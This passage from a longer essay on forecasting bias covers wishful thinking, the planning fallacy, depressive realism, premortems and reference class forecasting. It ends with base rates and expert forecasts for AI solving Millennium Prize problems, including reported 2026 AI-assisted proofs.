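Massey and colleagues also tried to show that the fans' wishes caused the lean. Because fans might favour good teams or know more about their own, the analysis allowed for the bookmakers' expected margin, the team's record and how familiar the fan was with it. People were still 16 percentage points more likely to predict a win for a team if it was their favourite. Half of the fans also rated each week how badly they wanted their team to win, and they predicted more wins in the weeks when they wanted the win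 more. But they gave the rating after making the prediction, and predicting a win may have made them want it more. The study was also not an experiment, because the researchers did not assign the fans their teams.

Fans could predict wins in 69% of games while overestimating their teams' chances only slightly. Suppose a fan's team has an even chance in every game, but she always thinks it has a 52% chance. If asked who will win, she will name her team every time, even though she overestimates its chances by only 2 percentage points. In a 2012 follow-up, *Is Optimism Real?*, Simmons and Massey offered fans $50 for correctly predicting the winner of a single game, and fans still strongly favoured their own team. It therefore seems unlikely that they predicted wins only to show support, but neither study measures how many percentage points wanting a win adds to fans' estimates of its probability.

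### Predicting one's own work

Krizan and Windschitl left out outcomes that people control, which excluded most forecasts people make about their own projects. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross studied such forecasts in *Exploring the "planning fallacy"* (1994). The planning fallacy is underestimating the time or cost of one's own task despite knowing that similar tasks overran. Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 55.5, and only about 30% finished in the time they had predicted. They also estimated how long the work would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those estimates averaged 48.6 days, about a week less than the theses actually took.

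In a related study, Buehler and colleagues asked students for dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing a project. Only 13% finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date. People can make such errors even when they remember the past. Canadian taxpayers knew when they had posted their tax forms in earlier years but expected to be quicker this time, and they posted them about a week later than they had predicted.

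Buehler and colleagues think people make these forecasts by imagining how the task will go. A student pictures herself finishing the reading on Monday and writing from Tuesday, and she bases her predicted finishing date on that plan. Her earlier essays were late, one because of flu and another because of a broken laptop, but she doesn't allow for such problems in her plan for this one.

When Buehler and colleagues gave other people information about a student's task, these observers predicted a later finish than the student did and relied more on past experience. They were taking the outside view, which means predicting from the record of similar cases. They also had less reason to favour a hopeful plan, since it wasn't theirs. But the observers were biased too, and tended to overestimate how long the work would take. Other researchers found that observers predicted someone's exam score or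 generosity less hopefully and more accurately than that person did.

Wanting to finish a task early seems to be part of why people underestimate how long it will take. In a 1997 experiment, Buehler, Griffin and Heather MacDonald found that people with an incentive to finish quickly made more optimistic predictions and thought more about their plans and less about the past. The incentive seems to have affected their predictions by changing what they paid attention to. But people also underestimate how long their past tasks took, which would make their forecasts too short even if they didn't want to finish early. In one experiment the optimism disappeared when people made their predictions anonymously, so some of it may be an attempt to impress others.

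### Betting on other people's goals

If observers are less optimistic than the person doing the task, a crowd of observers with something to gain from accuracy should forecast even more accurately. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested this on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on yes-or-no questions and the price of a "yes" bet serves as the crowd's probability. Many users open markets about themselves, asking, for example, whether they will go to the gym three times this week. The paper compared 6,150 of these self-markets, from 1,660 people, with 6,272 markets about external events, such as elections and sports, opened by people who had never made a market about themselves.

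| | Self-markets | External markets |
|---|---|---|
| Average final price | 49.4% | 42.8% |
| Share that came true | 45.0% | 41.9% |
| Slant towards "yes" | +4.4 points | +0.9 points |
| Slant when the final price was 20–80% | +9.4 points | +1.2 points |
| Brier score | 0.105 | 0.049 |

The final prices of self-markets were 4.4 points too high, while those of external markets were nearly right. Adjusting for the markets' size, length and price reduces the difference between the two kinds from 3.5 points to 2.2, and among people who opened both kinds it is 1.9. The difference is small, but it appeared in all 25 variations of the analysis that Chen and colleagues tried.

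They trace the slant to observers' trading after the market opened. Nearly all the markets opened at 50%, Manifold's default. At that price, people's goals were, if anything, slightly underpriced compared with external events, because more of them came true. After a day of trading, goals came true 2.4 percentage points less often than external events at the same price, and the gap was 5.3 points a week before the markets closed. On the first day, observers lowered the price of external events by 4.5 points on average, towards the rate at which such events happen. They lowered the price of people's goals by only 0.8 points, although only 44% of those goals came true.

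In absolute terms, though, observers left a slant in place rather than creating one, because the default of 50% was already too high. Over the first day, human observers lowered the average price in self-markets by 1.1 points, while the person's own bets raised it by 2.9 and automated traders by 0.9.

But the person's own bets can't be the whole explanation, because the optimistic slant was larger in markets where she placed none. Final prices in those markets were 5.7 points more optimistic than in markets on external events whose creators never traded. On the first day, observers raised the price of personal goals by 0.7 points and lowered the price of external events by 4.3 points, although the two came true at nearly the same rate (38% and 37%).

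Questions about unwanted outcomes, by contrast, showed almost no slant. Chen and colleagues found 294 self-markets about outcomes such as relapsing, falling ill or missing a deadline. Their final prices averaged 27.7%, and the events happened 27.2% of the time. Observers had lowered these prices by 6.4 points on the first day.

Much of the later correction came from the person herself. Between opening and closing, trading moved the average self-market 27.8 points towards the eventual outcome. Her own bets supplied 10.6 of those points (38%), compared with 9% for the creators of external markets. Almost half of her contribution came on the last day, when she knew how often she had been to the gym and might still have time to go again. She also usually reported the result herself.

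Correcting the bias afterwards helped very little. Chen and colleagues fitted a recalibration to markets from before 2025 and applied it to later ones, but the Brier score for self-markets improved by only 1.5%, which was indistinguishable from zero. The table suggests that the main problem was poor discrimination, which lowering all the prices can't fix. The Brier score for self-markets is 0.056 worse than for external markets, and about 0.049 of that comes from prices being worse at separating people who would succeed from those who would fail.

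### Hope or lack of information

Chen and colleagues consider two explanations for the slant. In the motivational one, observers come to share the person's hopes and bet accordingly. This fits how they treated goals and misfortunes, since they kept the price of goals up and pushed the price of misfortunes down by selling. But if they were siding with the person, they should have priced her misfortunes too low, and the 294 markets don't clearly show that. When two research assistants classified a sample of questions by hand, misfortunes seemed underpriced by 4.2 points, but that estimate depends largely on nine questions and is consistent with no underpricing. Misfortunes are also uncommon, so bettors who knew how rarely they happen would have sold them even if they cared nothing for the person.

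Observers who had traded in a person's earlier markets picked the winning side about as often as strangers did, and strangers made 67% of observers' "yes" purchases. This counts somewhat against the motivational explanation, though having traded in someone's earlier market is a poor measure of friendship. All of these comparisons were exploratory, and even the difference between wanted and unwanted outcomes could be due to chance once Chen and colleagues correct for the number of tests they ran.

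The other explanation is a lack of information. An observer knows that someone intends to finish a draft by Friday, but knows little about whether she usually meets such goals. This easily explains why the prices did a poor job of separating the goals people met from the ones they missed, but it doesn't by itself explain why the prices were too high. For the prices to be too high, observers must also have treated a stated goal as better evidence than it is, much as the thesis students did with their own plans. They could make this mistake without wanting any particular outcome. It would also explain why the slant was 6.3 points for goals that depend on effort, such as exercising or writing, but 3.3 points for outcomes that partly depend on others, such as job offers, though that difference, too, may be due to chance.

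The informational explanation seems better supported insofar as the prices clearly lacked information, but it is less certain that this lack explains the slant. Observers could see a person's earlier results on her profile and seem to have used them. Markets created by people with the worst records had an average final price of about 41%, compared with 54% for those with the best, and Chen and colleagues could not improve the prices by combining them with the record. Yet the prices were too high for both groups. An experiment to separate the two explanations would have to give observers the same information while varying how much they care about the person.

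Advice to ask an outsider about one's plans is based on experiments such as Buehler's, in which observers had information about the task and used past experience. The Manifold results suggest that being an outsider isn't enough to make a forecast accurate, because someone who hears only the goal may accept it too readily, even with a reason to be accurate. The results don't show that outsiders forecast worse than the people concerned, because Chen and colleagues had no probabilities from those people, whose forecasts may have been much more than 4.4 points too high.

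An outsider is probably still worth asking, but she should know how often similar plans have worked and, ideally, how far this one has progressed. Asking more outsiders won't help much if none of them has this information. Chen and colleagues suggest that inviting people to report their progress may improve forecasts more than attracting more observers would, though this has yet to be tested.

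## Whether low mood or deliberate pessimism improves judgement

Outsiders tend to forecast a project more soberly than the person doing it, partly because they have less reason to hope. Someone in low spirits might have the same advantage in judging her own affairs. Psychologists call this depressive realism, and psychology courses have taught for decades that it sometimes occurs. The idea comes from a 1979 paper by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson, subtitled "Sadder but wiser?"

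### The button and the light

Alloy and Abramson tested 288 students, half of whom had reported symptoms of depression on a questionnaire. Each student had a button and a green light. On every trial she could press the button or leave it alone, and then the light either came on or didn't. Afterwards she rated how much control she'd had over it. The right answer is the difference that pressing made:

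control = P(light after pressing) − P(light after not pressing)

If the light comes on 75% of the time whether or not a student presses the button, the button does nothing and the right answer is zero. A student who presses almost every time could easily miss this, because she sees the light come on after three out of four presses.

The depressed students' ratings of their own control were surprisingly accurate in all four experiments. The other students thought a useless button controlled the light when the light came on often or brought something they wanted. When the light brought something they didn't want, they underestimated the control they really had.

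But accuracy about a useless button is weak evidence of good judgement. Suppose Ann always rates her control at 10 out of 100 and Beth always rates hers at 50. If the button does nothing, Ann is off by 10 points and Beth by 50. If it gives 60% control, Ann is off by 50 and Beth by 10. Neither can tell a working button from a useless one, and Ann seems to have better judgement only if the experimenter chooses a useless one.

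Alloy and Abramson included buttons that worked, so a habit of giving low estimates of control can't explain all their results. But some later experiments used only buttons that had no effect, and in those, anyone who tends to assume she has little influence will look realistic.

*Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* (Blanco, Matute and Vadillo, 2012) gives another reason for the low ratings. In the study, 49 students pressed a key to try to bring back a flash on a screen, which returned quickly on 76% of trials whatever they did. Students with more depressive symptoms rated their control slightly lower and pressed the key much less often. Once the analysis allowed for how often people pressed, depressive symptoms made almost no difference to the ratings.

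A student who presses on 45 of the 50 trials will see about 34 quick flashes follow a press, but will see what happens without a press only five times. Someone who presses half the time can compare the two. When Blanco and colleagues used instructions to change how often another 198 students pressed, the link between depression and ratings disappeared. The gloomier students in the first study therefore seem to have had better evidence because they were passive, rather than better judgement. Passivity would be a handicap in judging what happens when one tries hard.

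### Attempts to repeat the result

*Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) repeated the task with 246 online workers and 134 students, using a design registered in advance. Each person played 40 rounds. Some had a button that did nothing, with a light that came on either a quarter or three-quarters of the time, and the rest had some real control over the light. Everyone also estimated their score on an intelligence test, as a check for overconfidence.

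Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic* reports that people with more depressive symptoms were no more realistic on either task. Among the students, depression had little to do with ratings of control. Among the online workers, the more depressed people overestimated their control, the reverse of the 1979 result, though the researchers suspected that anxiety might be responsible.

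Alloy was not persuaded. In an interview in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, she said the new team had repeated only the second of the four original experiments, which had the least robust findings, and had changed the procedure. They asked people about the light throughout the task instead of only at the end, and they screened for depression before the day of the experiment, so moods could have changed in between. She also said depressive realism occurs only under certain conditions, and called the claim that depressed people see the world more accurately "too broad and general a statement".

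Her best point is that the non-depressed people in the new study did not show the usual illusion of control, so the study can't show whether depression protects people from it. But Venkatesh, Moulds and Mitchell had already run an experiment without this problem, reported in *Testing for Depressive Realism in a Clinically Depressed Sample*. They used the conditions in which earlier researchers had found the effect: a useless button, a light that came on in 30 of 40 trials, a 15-second wait between trials, and a single rating at the end. They compared 28 people diagnosed with depression in an interview with 39 others. Both groups thought they had control, and their ratings did not differ. With so few people, though, the researchers could easily have missed a difference of less than about half a standard deviation.

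The average effect across the literature is small. *Depressive realism* (Moore and Fresco, 2012) combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants and found that depressed people were more realistic by 0.07 standard deviations. If that is right, a randomly chosen depressed person will give a less rosy answer than a randomly chosen non-depressed person about 52% of the time. In studies that could compare people's answers with a known truth, the difference was only 0.03 standard deviations.

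Alloy may still be right that the effect is real in particular circumstances, but it seems fragile. *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, a review posted on LessWrong, describes a 1985 experiment by Victor Benassi and Heike Mahler in which students did the task while someone watched. The depressed students gave higher estimates of their own control than the other students did.

### Low mood and real forecasts

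Jain, Bearden and Filipowicz (2013), in *Depression and forecast accuracy*, tested forecasting itself rather than people's ratings of their control over a light. They asked people for probabilities of outcomes at the 2010 football World Cup, which none of them could influence. The more depressed forecasters were less accurate, mainly because their probabilities strayed further from the base rates, especially for unlikely events. Outsiders very rarely win the World Cup, so a forecaster who gives one a substantial chance will usually be less accurate, whatever her mood. The study gives no reason to prefer depressed forecasters, though it can't show that depression caused the errors.

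Jannati, Khalaf and Nguyen, in *The Up Side of Being Down*, reached a more favourable conclusion from company earnings forecasts that 1,754 people posted on the website Estimize between 2011 and 2016. The forecasts were slightly more accurate in quarters when more Americans reported a diagnosis of depression. A rise of one standard deviation in the share with a diagnosis went with errors about 3% smaller, and the improvement came mostly from optimistic forecasts. However, nobody measured the forecasters' moods. The depression figures came from a survey that asked a sample of the public whether a doctor or nurse had *ever* told them they had depression, which is weak evidence of how anyone felt that quarter. Jannati and colleagues checked many alternative explanations, including the state of the economy, but with only 21 quarters of data it is hard to rule out something else that changed over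 the same years.

Even if low mood lowered people's forecasts, this would help only those who had been too hopeful. Katyal, Huys and colleagues (2025), in *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence*, gave two groups, of 230 and 278 people, simple perception and memory games and adjusted the difficulty so that everyone got about 71% right. People with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were less confident in their answers and rated their overall performance lower, although they did just as well. They responded normally to feedback, but feeling sure of an answer raised their overall estimate less than it did for other people, which may be how someone stays underconfident despite repeated success.

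The same seems to happen when people predict how others will treat them. In *Biased belief priors versus biased belief updating*, a 2022 study, more depressed participants expected to be chosen as a partner less often. How often others actually chose them didn't explain these lower expectations.

### Sadness, fear and anger

Psychologists can also change people's moods and measure the effect on their estimates. In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had students read a short newspaper-style report of a death and then estimate how common various dangers were. The sad reports raised estimates for all kinds of dangers, and a happy story lowered them by a comparable amount. Johnson and Tversky had expected a narrower effect, with a report of a death from leukaemia, for instance, raising estimates mainly for similar diseases. One stranger's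 death from leukaemia is almost no evidence of how many people die in fires, so the change must have come from the readers' mood.

Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found in *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001) that whether a bad mood produces pessimism depends on the mood. They asked people to estimate their own chances of experiencing life events from a list adapted from Weinstein's study of unrealistic optimism. Fearful people gave pessimistic estimates, while angry people gave optimistic ones, much like those of happy people. The same difference appeared when Lerner and Keltner induced fear and anger. They argue that this is because fear comes with a sense of uncertainty and lack of control over events, whereas anger comes with a sense of certainty and control.

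Weinstein's scale can make unbiased people look optimistic, but that doesn't explain why people randomly assigned to feel anger or fear answer differently. The scale doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, but a later experiment gives some idea. In the autumn of 2001, Lerner and three colleagues induced fear or anger in a national sample of 973 Americans and asked about the risk of terrorism. Fear raised the estimates and anger lowered them. On average, people put their own chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year at about 20%, which was far too high. The angry people were therefore closer to the truth, but only because people were already overestimating the risk. Anger could also make a driver underestimate the risk of overtaking a lorry on a bend, which could be fatal.

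"Negative mood" is therefore too broad a category for predicting which way a forecast will lean. A research team that has just lost its funding may be frightened or angry, and someone who knows only that its morale is low can't tell whether to adjust its forecasts up or down.

### Low expectations as preparation

Some anxious people expect to do badly despite a good record, and use the worry to prepare. Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor named this strategy defensive pessimism. In a 1986 experiment they gave students a set of puzzles and told some beforehand that, judging by their grades, they would probably do well. The defensive pessimists who received this reassurance did worse than those who didn't.

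In 1996 Stacie Spencer and Norem had people throw darts after different kinds of mental preparation. Defensive pessimists threw best after imagining what could go wrong and how they would recover, while habitual optimists threw best after relaxing. Each group threw worse when made to use the other's strategy.

Defensive pessimism can therefore improve performance, but its forecasts are too low. A student who has earned top marks in five courses and expects to fail the sixth is badly calibrated, even if the fear makes her study. Her past marks are a better guide to how she will do than her own forecast. She also may not need the low forecast, since Spencer and Norem varied what people rehearsed rather than the probability they gave to success. Perhaps she could expect a good mark and still go through what might go wrong.

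### Imagining failure on purpose

In a premortem, a method devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team does this kind of rehearsal deliberately and briefly. Before a project starts, the leader tells the team to imagine that it has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down why, they read out their reasons in turn, and the team looks for ways to strengthen the plan. People who would not normally criticise a popular project can do so here, because finding faults is the task.

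Klein wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%. The claim is based on *Back to the Future*, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, but that paper doesn't support it. Mitchell and colleagues studied the length and kind of explanations people gave, not whether the explanations were correct. They found that people gave longer and more concrete explanations when they treated an event as certain, and that it made little difference whether people imagined the event in the past or the future.

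In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins ran a more direct test, asking 178 people to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. But nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment can't show whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

Imagining trouble doesn't always change a forecast, either. Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues, including Buehler and Griffin, found in 2000 that people who described pessimistic scenarios for their own tasks still predicted much the same finishing times. They seem to have dismissed the scenarios as implausible. In a premortem, people assume that the project has failed, which may make failure harder to dismiss, but premortems have not yet been shown to make project forecasts more accurate.

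A related technique called "consider the opposite" has better evidence behind it. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people answer general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and estimate how likely they were to be right. People who first wrote down a reason they might be wrong were better calibrated. Writing down a reason they were right made no difference, presumably because they had already thought of some. In 1985 Stephen Hoch found something similar with business students predicting the results of their job searches. Their predictions became more accurate when they gave reasons a hoped-for result might not happen, but not when they gave reasons it might.

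Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested the technique in 1984 on people with strong views about the death penalty, who read studies for and against it. People judged the studies in favour of their own side even when told to be fair and unbiased, but not when asked whether they would have thought as well of a study if the same method had produced the opposite result. A few good reasons also seem to work better than many. In a 2002 experiment on hindsight, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found that asking people for ten ways events could have turned out differently backfired. People struggled to think of ten, and apparently concluded that no other outcome had been likely.

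These techniques correct a forecaster's initial error only if she considers the right alternative. Imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely, even without new evidence. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll found that people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning gave him a better chance than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. A premortem probably makes failure seem more likely in the same way, whether or not the team was too hopeful to begin with.

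Suppose a project has a 40% chance of success and a premortem lowers any team's forecast by 10 percentage points. A forecast that differs from 40% adds a penalty to the team's expected Brier score equal to the square of the difference. A team that began at 60% moves to 50%, which lowers its penalty from 0.04 to 0.01. A team that began at 40% moves to 30%, which raises its penalty from 0 to 0.01. A team that began at 20% moves to 10%, which raises its penalty from 0.04 to 0.09.

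The remedy is for the team to list the causes of an imagined failure, then imagine that the project has succeeded beyond expectation and list the causes of that too. The effects of merely imagining each outcome should then partly cancel, so any remaining change in the forecast should depend more on how good the reasons are. Imagining success matters most when the forecast is already low. When Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, he had no trouble thinking of reasons for failure. If he had imagined a flight in 1903 and asked how it happened, one answer might have been that the published lift tables were unreliable and someone had made better ones. The brothers built a small wind tunnel and made better tables themselves in the autumn of 1901.

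## Base rates and which past cases to count

Listing reasons for success and failure helps a forecaster adjust an estimate, but she first needs a sensible one to adjust, and the usual advice is to start from the base rate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who did much to spread this advice, often illustrated it with a project of his own in which he had not followed it.

In the 1970s Kahneman persuaded the Israeli Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course on judgement and decision-making. His team included teachers, psychology students and Seymour Fox, an expert on curriculum design. After a year they had an outline and a couple of chapters, and Kahneman asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Fox how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. Fox said that about 40%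 of them had never finished, and that he couldn't think of one that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. When Kahneman asked how their team compared, Fox said he thought it was slightly below average.

Fox's own written estimate had been about two years, like everyone else's. He knew how similar projects had gone but hadn't thought of using that knowledge until Kahneman asked. The team discussed his answer for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took eight years. By then the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used it.

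Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky called the team's forecasting method the inside view, because it works from the details of the case at hand. The team had looked at the chapters it had written and assumed the rest would go at the same speed. Nobody could have predicted the particular illnesses, divorces and bureaucratic delays that followed. The outside view works from the record of similar cases, so nobody has to predict such troubles. Earlier teams had troubles of their own, and their finishing times include the resulting delays.

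### Using the record to correct a forecast

A forecaster who takes the outside view doesn't have to throw away what she knows about the case. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky suggested a way of combining the two, using the example of an editor who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. Suppose that, given any two manuscripts, she can tell which will sell better 80% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, so she is 60% of the way from guessing to perfection, and she should keep 60% of the difference between her estimate and the average:

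4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies

An editor who can't tell good prospects from bad ones should forecast the base rate, 4,000, for every book. The better she can tell them apart, the further her forecasts can depart from the base rate, but if she has never checked how well she does this, she may depart too far.

The Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed reference class forecasting, a procedure for applying the outside view to public works. In 2002 he and two colleagues published a study of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Almost nine in ten had cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, and forecasts had not improved in 70 years.

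The forecaster first chooses a class of past projects that is large enough to give usable statistics but similar enough to the new project. She then works out how often those projects went over budget and by how much. Finally, she places the new project in this distribution and raises its budget according to how much risk of an overrun the funder will accept. In guidance that Flyvbjerg helped write for Britain's Department for Transport in 2004, a rail project needed an extra 40% to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

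Reviewers soon applied these figures to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies, which made about £320 million. Treating the tram as a rail project gives

- £255 million × 1.40 = £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget
- £255 million × 1.57 = £400 million for an 80% chance

Based on past rail projects, the promoters' budget was more likely than not to be too small, even with the contingency. Edinburgh opened a tram line in 2014, shorter than the city had planned, at a cost of £776 million. Plans and prices had changed too much for a direct comparison, but the case shows a limit of the method. Knowing that a budget has an 80% chance of being enough doesn't help planners estimate how large the overrun will be in the one case in five where it falls short.

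The correction also treats every rail project alike. It removes the average bias from a set of budgets, much as a negative intercept does in the recalibration model, but a funder can't use it to predict which of two railways will overrun more.

### Budgets that planners do not believe

Flyvbjerg doubted that optimism explains most of these overruns. In a 2002 paper subtitled "Error or Lie?", he and his colleagues concluded that promoters mostly understate costs deliberately, to get projects approved. He calls this strategic misrepresentation. They argued that honest mistakes would produce overestimates about as often as underestimates, and that planners should have learned from them over 70 years. Planners Flyvbjerg later interviewed in Britain said they often knew that a budget was too low, but that a realistic one would have hurt the project's chances of funding.

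If Flyvbjerg is right that planners deliberately understate costs, teaching them about base rates won't fix these forecasts. A planner may privately make a more accurate estimate and still put the low figure in the application. A funder can add 57% to that figure, but a planner who expects the addition can start lower. Flyvbjerg therefore also proposed changing the incentives, for example by making promoters pay part of any overrun and having outsiders review their forecasts.

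Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau pointed out in 2013 that overruns can occur without lies or optimism. Suppose 20 planned roads would each cost £100 million, and honest engineers estimate ten of them at £80 million and ten at £120 million. If the government builds only the ten with the lower estimates, every road it builds will overrun by 25%, although the average of all 20 estimates was exactly right. This would also continue for 70 years, because the engineers aren't making a mistake they could learn to avoid. Overruns on finished projects therefore can't show that planners are liars or optimists, and nobody learns what the rejected roads would have cost. The interviews are better evidence of lying, though they can't show how much of the total overrun lying explains.

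### Training people to look for comparison classes

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, which removes most of the incentive to misstate a forecast. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, entered thousands of volunteers in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015 on events such as elections, treaties and wars. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module that took less than an hour and taught them to average several estimates, watch for overconfidence and other common errors, and look for comparison classes, the project's name for reference classes.

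In 2016 Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported that forecasters given an hour's training had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones in all four years of the study. That is a large gain for so little training. For someone with a Brier score of 0.20, a 10% improvement is 0.02, which is the amount a constant error of 14 percentage points would add to the score.

The project assigned people at random, so the training almost certainly caused the improvement. But the module taught several techniques together, so the trials can't show how much of the gain came from comparison classes. Trained forecasters who mentioned comparison classes when explaining their forecasts tended to be more accurate. That could be because using comparison classes helped, because better forecasters use them more, or because questions with an obvious comparison class are easier.

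Most of the tournament's questions were also about kinds of events that happen often, such as elections and treaties, so there was a usable record of past cases. The advice is harder to follow when an event has happened only once.

### One solution in 25 years

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in papers he posted in 2002 and 2003. In August and September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute used its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys to ask for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" another of the seven. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median answer from 277 experts was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The median for 2030 from 58 superforecasters was almost the same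 as the experts'.

If solutions arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n), where n is the number expected in the period. One solution in 25 years means 0.2 in five years, so

1 − e^(−0.2) = 18%

This is close to the panel's median, but it isn't the only way to count. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also helped write the LEAP study, rejected it in an interview, the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He pointed out that the problems are much older than the prize. Mathematicians have had the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, since the nineteenth century, and Mayland put the average age of the seven problems at about 100 years. That makes 700 problem-years with one solution. Six problems over five years add another 30 problem-years, so the expected number of solutions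 is 30/700, or 0.043, and

1 − e^(−0.043) = 4%

The two base rates differ by a factor of more than four, although both come from the same single success. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and there is no formula for choosing the right class. Hans Reichenbach, writing in the 1940s, recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but narrowing a class usually makes its statistics less reliable. The commuter in the train example had the same choice between 200 ordinary mornings and twelve snowy ones.

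Sometimes, though, one count is clearly worse. The institute chose its seven problems because nobody had solved them by 2000, so the years before 2000 could not have contained a solution. Fermat's Last Theorem had been open for more than 350 years when Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and a similar list drawn up in 1990 would surely have included it. A count that starts in 2000 has seven open problems for about three years and six for about 22, or 153 problem-years. The expected number of solutions over the next five years is then 30/153, and the chance of a solution is again 18%.

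Even so, the 18% figure is very uncertain. With only one success, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one solution in 1,000 years to more than five in 25 years, which corresponds to a 0.5% to 67% chance of a solution over five years. Both counts also cover only attempts made by people, so they can't be used to estimate how much AI would add or how often a solution would need its help.

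The panel split accordingly, with a quarter of the experts putting the chance by 2030 at 10% or less and another quarter putting it at 50% or more. According to LEAP, many of those with low forecasts cited the single solution in 25 years, while those with high forecasts mostly ignored base rates or argued that AI changes everything. They pointed instead to recent progress on mathematical tests and to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. One expert with a low forecast cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

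### How Mayland reached 40%

Mayland began with the wording, under which AI's contribution to a solution counted as substantial assistance only if five specialists judged it original, important and probably impossible without AI. He also took "solved" to mean that the Clay Mathematics Institute had recognised the solution. The institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A solution would therefore have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027, so Mayland put the probability of a qualifying solution by the end of 2027 at 2%.

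For the later dates, he thought Hassabis's statement was the most important evidence, so he had to decide how far to trust the head of an AI company talking about his own product. He was unsure how much the mathematical tests meant, because the prize problems take long, sustained thought. But tasks people find extremely hard are sometimes easy for machines, so he tried not to let his own sense of the difficulty lower his forecast.

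Then he did a premortem in both directions. If his forecast turned out too high, he would probably have believed too much hype. If it turned out too low, he would have overestimated how hard the problems were for AI. He thought the second error was more likely, since AI was already helping with the work and would not get worse. He settled on 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

His estimate of 40% was twice the median, and he was surprised that others hadn't given more weight to Hassabis's statement. He acknowledged that some might never have seen it, or might have taken the institute's fine print more seriously than he had.

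### Two proofs in eleven weeks

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations can break down in a finite time, along with a version that a computer could check. A week earlier, the company had heard rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems, and it set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained. As many as 10,000 copies worked at once, and they solved Navier–Stokes in about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (The Pioneer, *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026).

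Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported the next day that several independent checking programs had confirmed it.

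Only days before, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus had been that the Riemann hypothesis would be settled in 2035 (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that superforecasters in a later LEAP survey gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

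These results don't prove that 20% was a bad forecast in 2025. Mayland's main piece of evidence was a prediction by Hassabis that did not quite come true. He was nearly right about the timing, but a rival company produced the Navier–Stokes proof.

Mayland isn't certain to score better than the median. If the institute has to recognise a solution first, the answer for 2027 must be no, because a two-year wait from September 2026 would end in September 2028. For the 2030 answer to be yes, a suitable outlet would have to publish one of the proofs by the end of 2028, and the institute would then have to act quickly. The institute took more than seven years to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture. Alpöge released no conventional paper, so someone may have to write one before a journal can publish the proof.

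| Forecast | Probability | Brier score if the answer is yes | Brier score if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayland, by 2027 | 2% | 0.960 | 0.0004 |
| Median expert, by 2027 | 10% | 0.810 | 0.010 |
| Mayland, by 2030 | 40% | 0.360 | 0.160 |
| Median expert, by 2030 | 20% | 0.640 | 0.040 |

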